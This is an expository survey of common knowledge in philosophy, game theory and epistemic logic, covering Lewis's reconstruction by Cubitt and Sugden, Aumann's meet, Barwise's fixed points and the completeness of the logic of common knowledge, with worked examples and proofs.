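Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden gave up sets of states in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003). On their interpretation, each person endorses a logic of reasoning, which consists of propositions she treats as self-evident and rules for drawing inferences from them. The rules can be inductive as well as deductive. She has reason to believe something if it is true within that logic, either as self-evident or as a conclusion. A indicates F to Dora if her logic has a rule for inferring F from the fact that A holds.

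They called A a *reflexive common indicator* of F in a group if it meets four conditions for all members i and j. Three of them follow Lewis's closely:

- If A holds, i has reason to believe that A holds.
- A indicates to i that j has reason to believe that A holds.
- A indicates F to i.

The fourth expresses the premise about shared standards:

- If A indicates something to i, then i has reason to believe that A indicates it to j.

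Cubitt and Sugden also listed five axioms for indication. Four are detachment, entailment (if A entails B, then A indicates B), conjunction (if A indicates two things separately, it indicates both together) and transitivity. The fifth concerns other people's reasons to believe something. In the form the proof requires, if A indicates to Dora that Max has reason to believe that A holds, and Dora has reason to believe that A indicates F to Max, then A indicates to Dora that Max has reason to believe F.

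The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives their proof line by line. Where Lewis made one move to reach the second level, they make two. Writing "A ind_D F" for "A indicates F to Dora", the lines for that level are:

1. A ind_D F (third condition)
2. R_D(A ind_M F) (from line 1, by shared standards)
3. A ind_D R_M F (from line 2 and the second condition, by the axiom about other people)
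4. R_D R_M F (from line 3 and R_D A, by detachment)

The third level repeats lines 2 to 4 with a reason to believe F in place of F. Splitting Lewis's inference from line 1 to line 3 into two steps makes it easier to see what one must deny to reject it. The step from line 1 to line 2 is an assumption about people, and it fails if they reason differently or have no reason to think they reason alike. The step from line 2 to line 3 needs only that Dora's own reasoning is deductively sound. If she has reason to believe that Max's standards take him from A to F, then she has reason to believe that if he has reason to believe A, he has reason to believe F.

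Cubitt and Sugden also worked out what would turn the endless reasons into endless beliefs. People would have to be faultless reasoners, who believe everything they have reason to believe, and A would have to be a basis for common knowledge that they reason this way. Given further assumptions about conjunction and entailment, common belief follows. Cubitt and Sugden acknowledged that these assumptions are unrealistic and that Lewis did not intend them.

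Vromen argues that their interpretation has drawbacks. One is that nobody can have reason to believe two contradictory conclusions, even when the evidence conflicts, because a consistent logic cannot contain both. For example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to believe that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to believe that he was not. Another is that everyone has reason to believe every logical truth, because everyone's logic includes all valid inferences. If people come to believe what they have reason to believe when it is not too hard to see, they should believe all the logical truths that are not too hard to work out, but Vromen doubts that they do.

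### Does Lewis's theory differ in kind from Aumann's?

Cubitt and Sugden argue more generally that economists lost something when they took their idea of common knowledge from Aumann. Aumann's partitions specify what a person knows in each state, but not how she came to know it. Lewis's theory describes steps of reasoning, so it can explain how common knowledge comes about.

Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, develop the contrast between Lewis's theory and Aumann's. Aumann later translated his model from sets into sentences, but the translation still describes only what people know, not how they work it out. Cubitt and Sugden warn that putting Lewis's theory into a framework like Aumann's tends to remove much of its originality. They mention several such reconstructions, including Vanderschraaf's, Sillari's and a probabilistic one by Cédric Paternotte.

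They are right about what partitions leave out. In the muddy children puzzle, whoever builds the model removes the state 000 for every child at once, but the model does not explain why a public statement has this effect and private letters do not. Lewis's second condition does explain it. Hearing the father speak in front of everyone indicates to each child that the others heard him too, while a private letter gives no such indication. The two approaches are still compatible, since Vanderschraaf's theorem shows that when people know the basis and reason symmetrically about it, Lewis's conditions give common knowledge in Aumann's sense. Aumann's partitions are convenient for checking whether something is common knowledge, and Lewis's conditions are convenient for explaining how it became so.

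### Awareness sets and composite reasons

Giacomo Sillari (2005) tried to keep the convenience of states while still distinguishing reasons to believe from actual beliefs. In his models, Dora has reason to believe whatever is true in all the states consistent with her information. In each state, she also has an awareness set, which contains the propositions she is aware of. She actually believes a proposition if she has reason to believe it and it is in her awareness set.

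This gives a simple picture of a finite mind. Dora may have reason to believe F at every level, but if her list ends with "Max believes F", her beliefs end there too. The picture does not explain why the list ends where it does. Vromen repeats Paternotte's objection that Sillari reduces rationality to a list of propositions and takes the list as given.

Vromen also finds a contradiction in Sillari's treatment of indication. On Sillari's definition, A indicates F to Dora if she has reason to believe A and, in the actual state, either A is false or F is true. Suppose the actual state is w, but Dora's information leads her to consider only another state, v, possible. The models allow this because reasons can be misleading. Let F be true in w, and let A be true and F false in v. Then Dora has reason to believe A because A is true in v, and A indicates F to her because F is true in w. Detachment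 therefore requires her to have reason to believe F, but she has no such reason because F is false in v. Sillari needs both the definition and detachment, and Vromen sees no obvious way to repair the theory. The idea that belief is a reason plus awareness does not depend on this definition of indication.

Vromen's own reconstruction starts from Lewis's word "thereby" and his phrase "this reason being j's reason to believe that A holds". Both suggest that one reason can be part of another, or identical with it. Vromen therefore treats reasons as objects and writes r :_i F for "r is a reason for i to believe F". If s is a reason for Dora to believe that A implies F, and r is a reason for her to believe A, they combine into a composite reason, s·r, for her to believe F.

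Both of Lewis's basic terms, "has reason to believe" and "indicates", can now be defined using one relation, "r is a reason for someone to believe F". Dora has reason to believe F if some r is a reason for her to believe F. A indicates F to her if she has a reason to believe that A implies F. When she also has a reason r to believe A, her reason to believe F contains r, as the word "thereby" in Lewis's definition of indication suggests it should.

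The second level starts from Dora's reason to believe that A implies F. Their shared standards give her a reason to believe that Max also has a reason to believe that A implies F. So she has a reason to believe that if he has a reason to believe A, he has a reason to believe F. She also has a reason to believe that A implies that he has a reason to believe A. She can link these two implications and conclude that A implies that he has a reason to believe F. Since she has a reason to believe A, she has a reason to believe that Max has a reason to believe F.

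Lewis had given only the first steps, but Vromen proves the result for all levels by induction. The proof requires people to have reasons to believe only two elementary logical truths, one about joining propositions with "and" and one about linking implications. They also need a reason to believe that other people can combine reasons as they do. Vromen still assumes, as Cubitt and Sugden did, that people have reason to think their standards are shared.

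This logic also suggests why people stop forming beliefs at some level even though they still have reasons to believe at higher ones. Each new level takes only a little more logic, but the composite reason supporting it grows longer, so a person may need to be more rational to turn that reason into a belief. Vromen offers this as a possible explanation that needs more work.

Treating reasons as objects allows Dora to have reasons on both sides of a question, such as whether Nixon was a pacifist. But in Vromen's logic, anyone with a reason to believe each of two propositions also has a reason to believe both together. Dora would then have a reason to believe that Nixon both was and was not a pacifist. A reason in this sense is weak, and the logic does not determine which reasons should prevail when they conflict. A theory of coordination has to explain that too, because Dora needs to decide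 whether to go to the bench.

### Checking endless levels with two

The assumption about shared standards covers infinitely many cases, one for each level, so nobody could check them all one at a time. In *Inferring Lewisian Common Knowledge Using Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Cranefield, Srivathsan and Pitt (2024) avoid this problem for software agents. Their program adapts Cubitt and Sugden's conditions and uses McCarthy's idea of "any fool". It keeps one model of what any fool perceives and believes, and a second of what any fool believes that any other fool perceives and believes.

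Cranefield and colleagues proved that if the two models have the same structure, as the paper defines it, the assumption holds at every level. The program can then infer common knowledge after checking the remaining conditions, without building a third model. They tried the method on a scenario where the agent had to recognise that the information on a public monument was common knowledge. The comparison is possible because the agent has explicit rules about how others reason. People rarely have such rules about each other, but the result shows that a finite reasoner can establish the whole series from a finite amount of information.

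### Gilbert's smooth reasoners

Margaret Gilbert (1989) dealt with the limits of human minds in another way. Her account starts from a common knowledge situation, in which each person

- has normal senses and normal powers of reasoning,
- has the concepts the situation calls for,
- perceives the other people,
- perceives that they too are normal and have the concepts,
- perceives that the fact holds, and
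- perceives that everyone else perceives it.

Gilbert then imagines a "smooth-reasoner" counterpart for each person. The counterpart perceives what the real person perceives, but has unlimited time, memory and reasoning ability, and perceives that the other counterparts have these too. If Dora and Max watch a vase fall while standing face to face, their counterparts can work through every finite level of "she knows that he knows". They can also know that all the finite levels hold, know that everyone knows this, and so on. Gilbert calls a fact that meets this condition open*. On her account, a fact is common knowledge among real people if it is open* to them and each of them knows that it is.

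Dora therefore needs to know one thing about what idealised versions of herself and Max would conclude, but does not have to reach those conclusions herself. Gilbert thinks this captures the ordinary idea that a fact is out in the open better than Lewis's account does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it follows that Dora also has the endless levels of knowledge only if people know everything their idealised counterparts work out, which Gilbert does not explicitly accept.

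Lewis's account covers more cases than Gilbert's. The situation Gilbert describes requires people to perceive one another, as Dora and Max do, but Lewis's drivers have reasons to believe things about people they have never met. Lewis also needs no imaginary reasoners, because he can say that the real Dora has the reasons even if she never thinks them through. Gilbert's definition is about knowledge, so it excludes the case where the park floods and what everyone had reason to believe turns out to be false.

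## Can common knowledge be defined without an infinite list?

Lewis and Gilbert both traced the endless levels to something finite, but neither offered a quick way to check whether a particular fact is common knowledge. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gave one. It explains common knowledge informally with the usual infinite list, but its formal definition uses only the agents' information partitions.

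### Merging the cells

A partition is at least as coarse as two others if each of its cells is a union of cells of the first and also a union of cells of the second. The meet of two partitions is the finest partition that is at least as coarse as both. Aumann defines A as common knowledge at state s if M(s) ⊆ A, where M(s) is the cell of the meet that contains s.

Suppose there are six states. Agent 1 has the cells {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, and agent 2 has {1}, {2,3}, {4} and {5,6}. To find the meet, we merge cells that overlap. Agent 1's cell {1,2} overlaps agent 2's cell {2,3} at state 2, and {2,3} overlaps agent 1's cell {3,4} at state 3. The meet therefore has two cells, {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}.

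Let A be the event {1,2,3,5,6}, which leaves out only state 4. By Aumann's definition, A is common knowledge at 5 and 6, because {5,6} lies inside A. It is not common knowledge at the other four states, because their cell contains 4. Working through the list gives the same answer:

| Event | Agent 1 knows it at | Agent 2 knows it at | Both know it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = {1,2,3,5,6} | {1,2,5,6} | {1,2,3,5,6} | E A = {1,2,5,6} |
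| E A = {1,2,5,6} | {1,2,5,6} | {1,5,6} | E^2 A = {1,5,6} |
| E^2 A = {1,5,6} | {5,6} | {1,5,6} | E^3 A = {5,6} |
| E^3 A = {5,6} | {5,6} | {5,6} | E^4 A = {5,6} |

Every later level is also {5,6}, so C A = {5,6}.

At state 1, both agents know A and both know that both know it, but the third level fails. Agent 1 cannot rule out state 2, where agent 2 could not rule out state 3, where agent 1 could not rule out state 4, where A is false. So agent 1 does not know that agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows A, even though agent 2 knows exactly which state they are in.

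When the number of states is finite, we can check the whole list in finitely many rounds. Each round either removes at least one state or changes nothing, and once a round changes nothing, later rounds change nothing either. For an event with k states, k rounds are therefore enough. The meet is still more convenient, because we compute it only once and can then check any event against its cells.

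Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, calls this same partition the "join". The name depends on whether an author counts coarser partitions as lower or higher.

### Why the meet gives the same answer as the list

Aumann's proof uses chains of states like the one from 1 to 4. A state is reachable from s if finitely many steps lead to it from s, each going to a state that some agent cannot tell apart from the previous one. Let R(s) be the set of states reachable from s. Since E^m A holds at s exactly when A holds at every state reachable from s in m steps, C A holds at s exactly when R(s) ⊆ A. It remains to show that R(s) and M(s) are the same set.

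- **Every reachable state is in M(s).** Each step stays within one agent's cell. M(s) consists of whole cells of every agent, so a chain that starts in M(s) can never leave it.
- **Every state in M(s) is reachable.** Each state is reachable from itself, we can follow any chain backwards, and we can join two chains end to end. The sets of reachable states therefore form a partition. It is at least as coarse as each agent's, because all the states in an agent's cell are one step from each other. The meet is the finest partition of this kind, so M(s) cannot contain anything outside R(s).

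In the muddy children puzzle, we can get from any of the eight states to any other by changing one forehead at a time. Before the father speaks, the meet therefore has a single cell, and the children have common knowledge only of events that hold in all eight states. His announcement removes 000 and leaves the other seven states connected, so it is now common knowledge that somebody is muddy. If all the children answer "No" to the first question, the remaining states are still connected, and it is common knowledge that at least two children are muddy.

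### Events that everyone notices

An event X is self-evident if everyone knows it whenever it holds (X ⊆ E X). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Milgrom called such events "public events", and Ken Binmore and Adam Brandenburger called them "common truisms". In the example with six states, the nonempty self-evident events are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6} and the set of all six states. In general, they are the cells of the meet and the unions of those cells, because an event is self-evident only if no agent has a cell that lies partly inside it and partly outside.

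This gives another definition without a list. A is common knowledge at s if some self-evident event contains s and lies inside A. Finding one such event is enough to show that something is common knowledge. When two friends standing face to face watch a vase fall, the event could be that the vase falls while both watch it and each other. Whenever this event happens, both friends know it, and it implies that the vase fell.

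A self-evident event plays much the same role as Lewis's basis for common knowledge. The encyclopedia suggests that for agents with partitions, a typical basis would be a cell of the meet. The idea also applies to beliefs, which may be false. In *Belief closure*, Lismont and Mongin (1995) studied how the infinite list relates to such definitions in modal logic. "Closure" in the title refers to propositions that everyone believes wherever they are true.

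### A definition that refers to itself

In 1977, Harman defined common knowledge differently, using a circular description. After the waiter in the encyclopedia's example says that the gravy was his fault, he and the guest are in a setting where both have heard him say so and both know that they are in this setting. The description is circular because it mentions the setting it describes, and Harman accepted this.

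Halpern and Moses describe the muddy children in the same way. When the father speaks, the children enter a state of knowledge S, rather than learning infinitely many facts one after another. In S, every child knows that somebody is muddy and that S holds. Halpern and Moses think this description is closer than the infinite list to how common knowledge actually arises.

A definition can be useful even if it mentions the thing it defines, just as an equation can be solvable even if its unknown is on both sides. For example, x = 6 − x has exactly one solution, 3. The logician Jon Barwise turned Harman's proposal into an equation between events. Let f(X) = E(A ∩ X), the event that everyone knows both A and X. A fixed point of f is an event X with f(X) = X, so X holds exactly when everyone knows both A and X.

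This equation usually has several solutions, unlike x = 6 − x. For the event A in the example with six states, it has two. Starting from the set of all states and applying f repeatedly gives {1,2,5,6}, then {1,5,6}, and then {5,6}, which f leaves unchanged. Starting from the empty event gives the empty event again, because nobody can know something that never holds.

The empty event therefore satisfies the equation whatever A is. If we used it to define common knowledge, nothing would ever be common knowledge. Other solutions can require common knowledge of more than A. Halpern and Moses point out that common knowledge of "A and B" solves the equation for A, whatever B is. For example, if A is the set of all six states, which everyone knows trivially, then {5,6} is a solution, but it holds only when the agents also have common knowledge that the state is 5 or 6. The greatest fixed point,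 which contains every other solution, is the right one because it requires nothing beyond common knowledge of A.

The equation always has a greatest solution. If X ⊆ Y, anyone who knows A and X also knows A and Y, so f(X) ⊆ f(Y). Let U be the union of all events X with X ⊆ f(X). Each such X lies inside f(X), which lies inside f(U) because X ⊆ U, so U ⊆ f(U). Applying f to both sides gives f(U) ⊆ f(f(U)), so f(U) is one of the events in the union. Therefore f(U) ⊆ U, and the two are equal. Any other fixed point is also one of the events in the union, so U contains it.

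Some authors call the same solution the "least". Lescanne (2007), in *Common knowledge logic in a higher order proof assistant*, ranks a proposition as less than another if the other implies it, so a proposition that is true in more states is smaller and a contradiction is the greatest proposition. This reverses the ordering of events, so the greatest solution among events is the least among propositions.

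Lescanne also writes the equation differently, as "A, and everyone knows X", whereas Barwise's is "everyone knows A and X". The two have the same solution for a group of people who know only truths, but they differ for a group with no members, where "everyone knows" is trivially true. For an empty group, Barwise's equation makes even a falsehood common knowledge, while Lescanne's makes common knowledge of A equivalent to A. Lescanne wanted the latter because the definition of "everyone knows" starts with the empty group and adds one member at a time.

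### Where the list and the fixed point part

Whenever a fixed point holds, the whole list holds. Suppose X is any fixed point. Whenever X holds, everyone knows A and X, so X ⊆ E A and X ⊆ E X. From X ⊆ E A we get E X ⊆ E^2 A, and therefore X ⊆ E^2 A. Repeating the step gives X ⊆ E^m A for every finite m. This half of the comparison between the fixed point and the list requires only that people who know something also know what it implies.

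To get from the list to the fixed point, we have to show that C A is itself a solution:

f(C A) = E(A ∩ E A ∩ E^2 A ∩ …) = E A ∩ E^2 A ∩ E^3 A ∩ … = C A

The second equality holds if knowledge distributes over infinite conjunctions, meaning that someone who knows each of infinitely many things also knows that all of them hold. This is always true in partition models, because a cell that lies inside each of infinitely many sets also lies inside their intersection. C A is then a fixed point, and it is the greatest because every other fixed point lies inside it.

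An invented model shows what happens otherwise. Its states are 0, 1, 2, … and one further state, ∞. At the numbered states the agents have ordinary cells: agent 1 has {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5}, … and agent 2 has {0}, {1,2}, {3,4}, …. At ∞, each agent knows an event exactly when the event contains ∞ and leaves out only finitely many states, so the agent can rule out any finite number of the numbered states but not all of them together.

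Let A be the event that leaves out only 0. Then E A leaves out 0 and 1, and in general E^m A leaves out the states from 0 to m. Each of these events leaves out finitely many states, so every finite level holds at ∞. But ∞ is the only state where all the levels hold, and at ∞ neither agent knows that the state is ∞. The agents therefore know A at every finite level without knowing that they do. The greatest fixed point is thus empty, even though the whole list holds at ∞.

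These agents are good reasoners by most standards. They know only truths, they know that they know them, and they can draw any conclusion that follows from finitely many things they know. Their only limitation is that they cannot combine infinitely many pieces of knowledge.

We could try to repair the list by extending it through the transfinite ordinals. The first new level is that everyone knows that all the finite levels hold, the next is that everyone knows that, and so on. Aviad Heifetz's *Iterative and fixed point common belief* (1999) shows that this works only in part. Where belief obeys the standard modal logic K, extended to infinite conjunctions, the finite levels already imply the fixed point. In a weaker logic, where people are guaranteed to believe only what follows from each of their beliefs taken singly, the fixed point implies every transfinite level, but no level implies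 the fixed point. In any one model the levels eventually stop getting stronger, and the level where they stop is equivalent to the fixed point, but no single level is high enough for every model.

Barwise's 1988 paper, "Three Views of Common Knowledge", compared the list, the fixed point and a third approach based on shared situations. Barwise argued, "contrary to accepted wisdom", that no two of them are equivalent, and that the fixed point is the best analysis of the ordinary idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave examples in which the list holds but the fixed point fails, while several later authors proved that the two are equivalent. These results are consistent because the proofs assume that knowledge distributes over infinite conjunctions. Barwise thought this assumption false for knowledge, but not so implausible for simply having information, at least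 in finite situations.

The assumption can also fail for practical reasons. Halpern and Moses define a weaker notion for networks in which messages always arrive but may take any length of time. Here "everyone knows" becomes "each member knows at some time". Suppose a machine learns the first level on the first day, the second level on the second day, and so on. It eventually knows each level, but it never knows them all on the same day. Halpern and Moses therefore define *eventual common knowledge* as a greatest fixed point, which implies the corresponding infinite list but is not equivalent to it. They chose the fixed point because it corresponds to actions that every machine is guaranteed to take eventually.

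They found the same difference when everyone comes to know something within a short interval rather than at the same instant. A machine may know at one moment in the interval that a light is on and at another that it is off. In this sense everyone can know each of two contradictory things without anyone ever knowing both together, so this kind of knowledge does not distribute even over a pair of propositions.

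The economist Kets studied players who can reason only to a finite depth. These players do not consider a statement with 58 nested beliefs in isolation, and for them too, the fixed point and the infinite list are not equivalent. Common belief is easier for them to attain than the list suggests. The fixed point can therefore be more demanding than the list for agents who cannot combine infinitely many pieces of knowledge, and less demanding for agents who would never finish the list.

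### Being in the same scene

The approach based on shared situations defines common knowledge in terms of the scene people are in. When the two friends watch the vase fall, the scene includes the falling vase and each friend seeing that very scene, so the scene is part of itself. In standard set theory no set can be a member of itself, so Barwise modelled these scenes in a set theory that allows it.

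A scene explains how people came to have common knowledge, whereas a fixed point describes the knowledge they end up with. The same knowledge can come from different scenes. The children could learn that somebody is muddy from the father's announcement or from a notice they all read together. This is a reason not to define common knowledge as sharing a particular kind of scene. Barwise thought shared situations still have their own role in explaining how people use common knowledge.

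*Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* connects this approach with Lewis, whose basis for common knowledge is also a feature of people's shared environment rather than of their minds. In the paper's main example, the basis is an environment where two players can see each other's faces and the same area of a stage.

### Must the agents know each other's partitions?

Aumann's definition uses both agents' partitions, and the agents seem to need them too. Ann apparently needs to know Bob's partition to work out what he knows. She also needs to know that he knows her partition to work out what he knows about her knowledge, and so on. If common knowledge of any fact first required common knowledge of the partitions, the definition would be circular.

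Aumann raised the point himself and replied that the assumption involves "no loss of generality", because the full description of a state includes how each person gets information. If Ann is unsure what Bob can observe, we have described the states too coarsely and should divide them further.

For example, suppose that Ann has seen a coin land heads but does not know whether Bob looked at it. We need four states to represent this, not just heads and tails: heads and Bob looked, heads and he didn't, tails and he looked, and tails and he didn't. One of Ann's cells contains the two heads states, and the other contains the two tails states. Bob can identify the state if he looked, and otherwise cannot tell heads from tails. Ann's doubt about Bob's information is now a doubt about the state. When both have seen heads, she knows that the coin landed heads but does not know that Bob knows it.

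In *The Algebra of Knowledge* (1994), Kaushik Basu argued that the standard framework is flawed because it implicitly treats the partitions as common knowledge and implies that everyone knows all the truths of science and medicine. He also argued that the meet does not accurately represent what Lewis had in mind.

Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, uses an example to show where the difficulty lies. Ann and Bob are interested in a number from 1 to 6. Ann's cells are {1,2}, {3,4,5} and {6}, and Bob's are {1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and {6}. Bob knows that the number is at most 4 exactly when it is 1, 2 or 3. "The number is at most 3" and "Bob knows that the number is at most 4" are therefore the same event, {1,2,3}.

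Suppose the number is 1. Ann cannot rule out 2, but she knows that the number is at most 3. She therefore knows, by the definition of K, that Bob knows it is at most 4. The natural objection is that she can draw this conclusion only if she knows Bob's partition.

Moscati replies that the objection confuses ordinary knowledge with the operator K. With ordinary knowledge, we may not realize that two descriptions refer to the same thing. Someone may see that 17 × 3 cannot be prime and still wonder whether 51 is. But K applies to sets of states, and a set is the same however we describe it. Within the model, Ann knows the event {1,2,3} under every description, so the model needs no further assumption about Bob's partition. The same reasoning applies at every level. Moscati thus agrees with Aumann, who in 1987 called common knowledge of the partitions a "theorem" and not an assumption, but Moscati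 finds Aumann's arguments for this debatable.

This answers the formal question, but part of Basu's complaint remains. Anyone who models the coin with only two states, which Bob can tell apart, assumes that Ann is certain he looked. No theorem can show that this assumption about Ann is true. If she might also doubt whether Bob knows that she looked, the model needs still more states. The modeller has to decide which doubts to include, and a fact can be common knowledge in a small model merely because the model leaves out doubts that real people have.

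Defining common knowledge by sentences and defining it by sets can give different results, even when the states are described in great detail. *The difference between common knowledge of formulas and sets* (1999) compares the meet with a definition based on which sentences of a logical language are common knowledge. In the standard logic for agents with partitions, the meet is finer, since two states can belong to different cells of the meet even though the same sentences are common knowledge at both.

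### The dog that did nothing

The meet requires partitions, and therefore negative introspection. A Sherlock Holmes story shows how negative introspection can fail. Holmes draws attention to what a dog did in the night, Inspector Gregory objects that it did nothing, and Holmes replies that this was the curious incident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Example of a Nonpartitional Knowledge function* bases a model on the story with two states, one with a break-in and one without.

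Suppose that a dog barks exactly when there is a break-in, and that Holmes's friend Watson can hear it. If it barks, Watson knows that there has been a break-in, so the set of states he considers possible is {break-in}. If it is silent, he does not think of the silence as evidence, so the set is {break-in, no break-in}. These sets overlap without being equal, so they are not the cells of a partition. When the dog is silent, Watson does not know that there has been a break-in, and he does not know that he doesn't know it. If he knew that he didn't know, he could conclude that there had been no break-in.

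If Inspector Gregory hears the same dog and reasons in the same way, both men know of a break-in whenever there is one. The break-in is therefore self-evident, so when it happens it is common knowledge between them. But merging the overlapping sets would produce a single cell containing both states, and Aumann's definition would then wrongly imply that the break-in is not common knowledge.

To get the right answer, we have to treat the steps between states as one-way. Watson can step from silence to a break-in, because he considers a break-in possible when the dog is silent, but he cannot step back. Samet calls the states reachable by such steps "commonly possible". He proved that if a proposition is common knowledge at a state, it is true and common knowledge at every state that is commonly possible there. The set of commonly possible states is still self-evident, because at any state in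 the set, nobody considers a state outside it possible. But different starting states can now give overlapping sets. The silent state gives a set containing both states, while the break-in state gives a set containing only itself.

The list and the greatest fixed point are still equivalent, because an agent still knows an event exactly when the event contains every state the agent considers possible, so knowledge still distributes over infinite conjunctions. Samet used this more general framework to extend Aumann's agreement theorem to people who are unaware of their own ignorance. If we also drop the requirement that whatever is known is true, the actual state may not be among those people consider possible, and the same construction gives common belief instead of common knowledge.

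## What are the laws of common knowledge in multi-agent epistemic logic?

Economists usually treat knowledge as an operation on events, while logicians write sentences about it in a formal language. They can then ask which sentences about common knowledge are true in every model, and whether a short list of axioms is enough to prove all of them. This field is called epistemic logic, and its modern form began with Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962).

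### Sentences and states

The language starts with sentences that have no logical parts, such as "Alice will be on time". Longer formulas use ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), → ("if … then"), K_i for each agent i, and C. As before, E p abbreviates K_1 p ∧ … ∧ K_n p. C has to be a basic symbol with its own meaning, because every formula is finite and cannot contain the endless list E p, E^2 p, E^3 p and so on.

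That meaning comes from Kripke models, named after the logician Saul Kripke. A Kripke model has a set of states (often called possible worlds), a record of which simple sentences are true at each state, and an accessibility relation R_i for each agent. If s R_i t, then in state s agent i considers t possible. The two important definitions are these:

- K_i p is true at s if p is true at every t with s R_i t.
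- C p is true at s if p is true at every state that we can reach from s by a chain of one or more steps, each following some agent's relation.

When every R_i is an equivalence relation, each one defines an information partition of the states, and C has the same meaning as in Aumann's models. Kripke models also allow other relations, which are needed to model belief.

Two states can differ even if the same simple sentences are true at both. In the earlier coin example, the two heads states differ in what Bob knows.

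No formula without C is equivalent to C p. One proof uses a row of states in which agent 1 cannot tell state 0 from state 1, agent 2 cannot tell 1 from 2, agent 1 cannot tell 2 from 3, and so on. In one model p is true at every state, and in another it is false only at the far end. The truth value at state 0 of a formula with at most d nested K symbols depends only on states within d steps. If the row is longer than that, the formula has the same truth value at state 0 in both models, but C p is true there only in the first.

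### The axioms

The axioms for individual knowledge correspond to conditions on the accessibility relations. In this table, p and q stand for any formulas.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on R_i |
|---|---|---|
| K | K_i(p → q) → (K_i p → K_i q) | none |
| T | K_i p → p | every state is accessible from itself |
| D | K_i p → ¬K_i ¬p | some state is accessible from every state |
| 4 | K_i p → K_i K_i p | if s R_i t and t R_i u, then s R_i u |
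| 5 | ¬K_i p → K_i ¬K_i p | if s R_i t and s R_i u, then t R_i u |

All the tautologies of propositional logic are also axioms, and there are two rules. Modus ponens lets us infer q from p and p → q. Necessitation lets us infer K_i p from p, but only if p is a theorem, so agents need not know everything that is true. The system with K, T, 4 and 5, called S5, is the usual logic of knowledge.

K and necessitation make the agents perfect reasoners. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues' introduction to epistemic logic, an agent who knows today's date and day of the week, and the rules of the calendar, also knows what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be.

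Common knowledge needs one more axiom and one more rule:

- **Fixed-point axiom:** C p → E(p ∧ C p).
- **Induction rule:** from p → E(q ∧ p), infer p → C q.

The axiom makes common knowledge a solution of the earlier equation X = E(A ∩ X), and any solution implies every finite level of mutual knowledge. The rule makes common knowledge the greatest solution, because it requires C q to be true whenever some self-evident condition p holds that guarantees everyone knows q.

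The rule is correct because if p → E(q ∧ p) is true at every state and p is true at s, then q and p are both true at every state one step away from s. Since p is true at those states, q and p are also true at every state two steps away, and so on along every chain. *A Model for Knowledge* notes that this argument works for any accessibility relations, so the same rule applies to belief.

The rule's premise has to be true at every state. In the earlier example with six states, A and E A both hold at state 1 but C A does not, so A → E A is true there while A → C A is false. John-Jules Meyer and Wiebe van der Hoek replaced the rule with the axiom C(p → E p) → (p → C p), which applies when it is common knowledge that everyone knows p if p is true. Lescanne used Coq, a program for checking proofs, to compare their system with one based on an induction rule, and showed that the two have the same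 theorems.

### A proof in seven lines

The following derivation shows that whatever is common knowledge is commonly known to be so:

1. (p ∧ C p) → (C p ∧ C p) (tautology)
2. K_i((p ∧ C p) → (C p ∧ C p)) (from 1, by necessitation)
3. K_i(p ∧ C p) → K_i(C p ∧ C p) (from 2, by axiom K)
4. E(p ∧ C p) → E(C p ∧ C p) (from 3, for every agent)
5. C p → E(p ∧ C p) (fixed-point axiom)
6. C p → E(C p ∧ C p) (from 4 and 5)
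7. C p → C C p (from 6, by the induction rule)

The proof does not use axiom 4. A group therefore has positive introspection about its common knowledge even if its members sometimes know things without knowing that they know them. Lescanne, who derived the same theorem, suggests that positive introspection may be a more appropriate law for groups than for individuals.

Similar proofs show that C p and C(p → q) together imply C q, and that every theorem is common knowledge. The logic therefore assumes common knowledge that everyone reasons perfectly, as the muddy children puzzle requires.

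Lescanne also proved a lemma for that puzzle: if it is common knowledge that at least k children are muddy, and everyone knows that the number is not exactly k, then it is common knowledge that at least k + 1 are muddy. The proof also needs the assumption that when nobody steps forward, each child knows that the others have ruled out k too. Lescanne first made this assumption an axiom and then made it only common knowledge among the children, like a rule of the game, and the lemma could be proved either way.

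### Completeness without compactness

One axiom and one rule are enough for common knowledge, even though it has infinitely many levels. The induction rule works like proof by induction in arithmetic, where a single general step replaces infinitely many checks. Logicians can also allow proofs with infinitely many premises. *Models for the common knowledge logic* (2024) discusses a system with an "ω-rule", which allows us to infer r → C p once we have proved r → E^m p for every m. This system has exactly the same theorems as the finite one.

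The finite system is sound, meaning that its theorems are true at every state of every model of the appropriate kind. It is also complete, meaning that every formula true at all those states is a theorem. The usual way to prove completeness is to build one large model whose states are consistent sets of formulas that would become inconsistent if any other formula were added. A formula is true at a state exactly when the state contains it.

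This method fails for common knowledge because the logic is not compact. In a compact logic, if the formulas in every finite subset of a set can be true together at some state, then so can all the formulas in the set. Consider the set containing ¬C p and E^m p for every m. Any finite subset has a highest level, such as E^3 p. In the row of states described earlier, let p be false only at state 4. At state 0, E p, E^2 p and E^3 p are true because p is true everywhere within three steps, but C p is false because a chain leads to state 4. A longer row works for any higher level. But the formulas in the whole set can never be true together, because C p is true whenever E^m p is true for every m.

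No finite proof can derive C p from the infinite list of premises E p, E^2 p, E^3 p and so on, because it would use only finitely many of them, and those leave open whether C p is true. For the same reason, the premises together with not C p form a consistent set under the usual definition, which requires only that no contradiction follow from any finite part. The canonical model would therefore have a state containing all of these formulas, even though they can't all be true together.

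The solution is to build a separate finite model for each unprovable formula. Its states are consistent sets of the formula's subformulas and their negations. For a formula of length k, 2^k states are enough. State t is accessible to agent i from state s only if t contains p whenever s contains K_i p, and t contains C p whenever s does. Axioms 4 and 5 require further conditions on accessibility.

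The proof uses the induction rule when a state s contains ¬C q, to show that some chain leads from s to a state where q is false. Suppose there is no such chain. Because the model is finite, we can write a formula r that means "the state is s or one that we can reach from s". With infinitely many states, r would be infinitely long and therefore not a formula. Each step from these states leads to one of them, and q is true there, so we can prove r → E(q ∧ r). By the induction rule, r implies C q. But then s is inconsistent, because it contains ¬C q. *Reasoning About Common Knowledge with Infinitely Many Agents* uses the induction rule in the same way.

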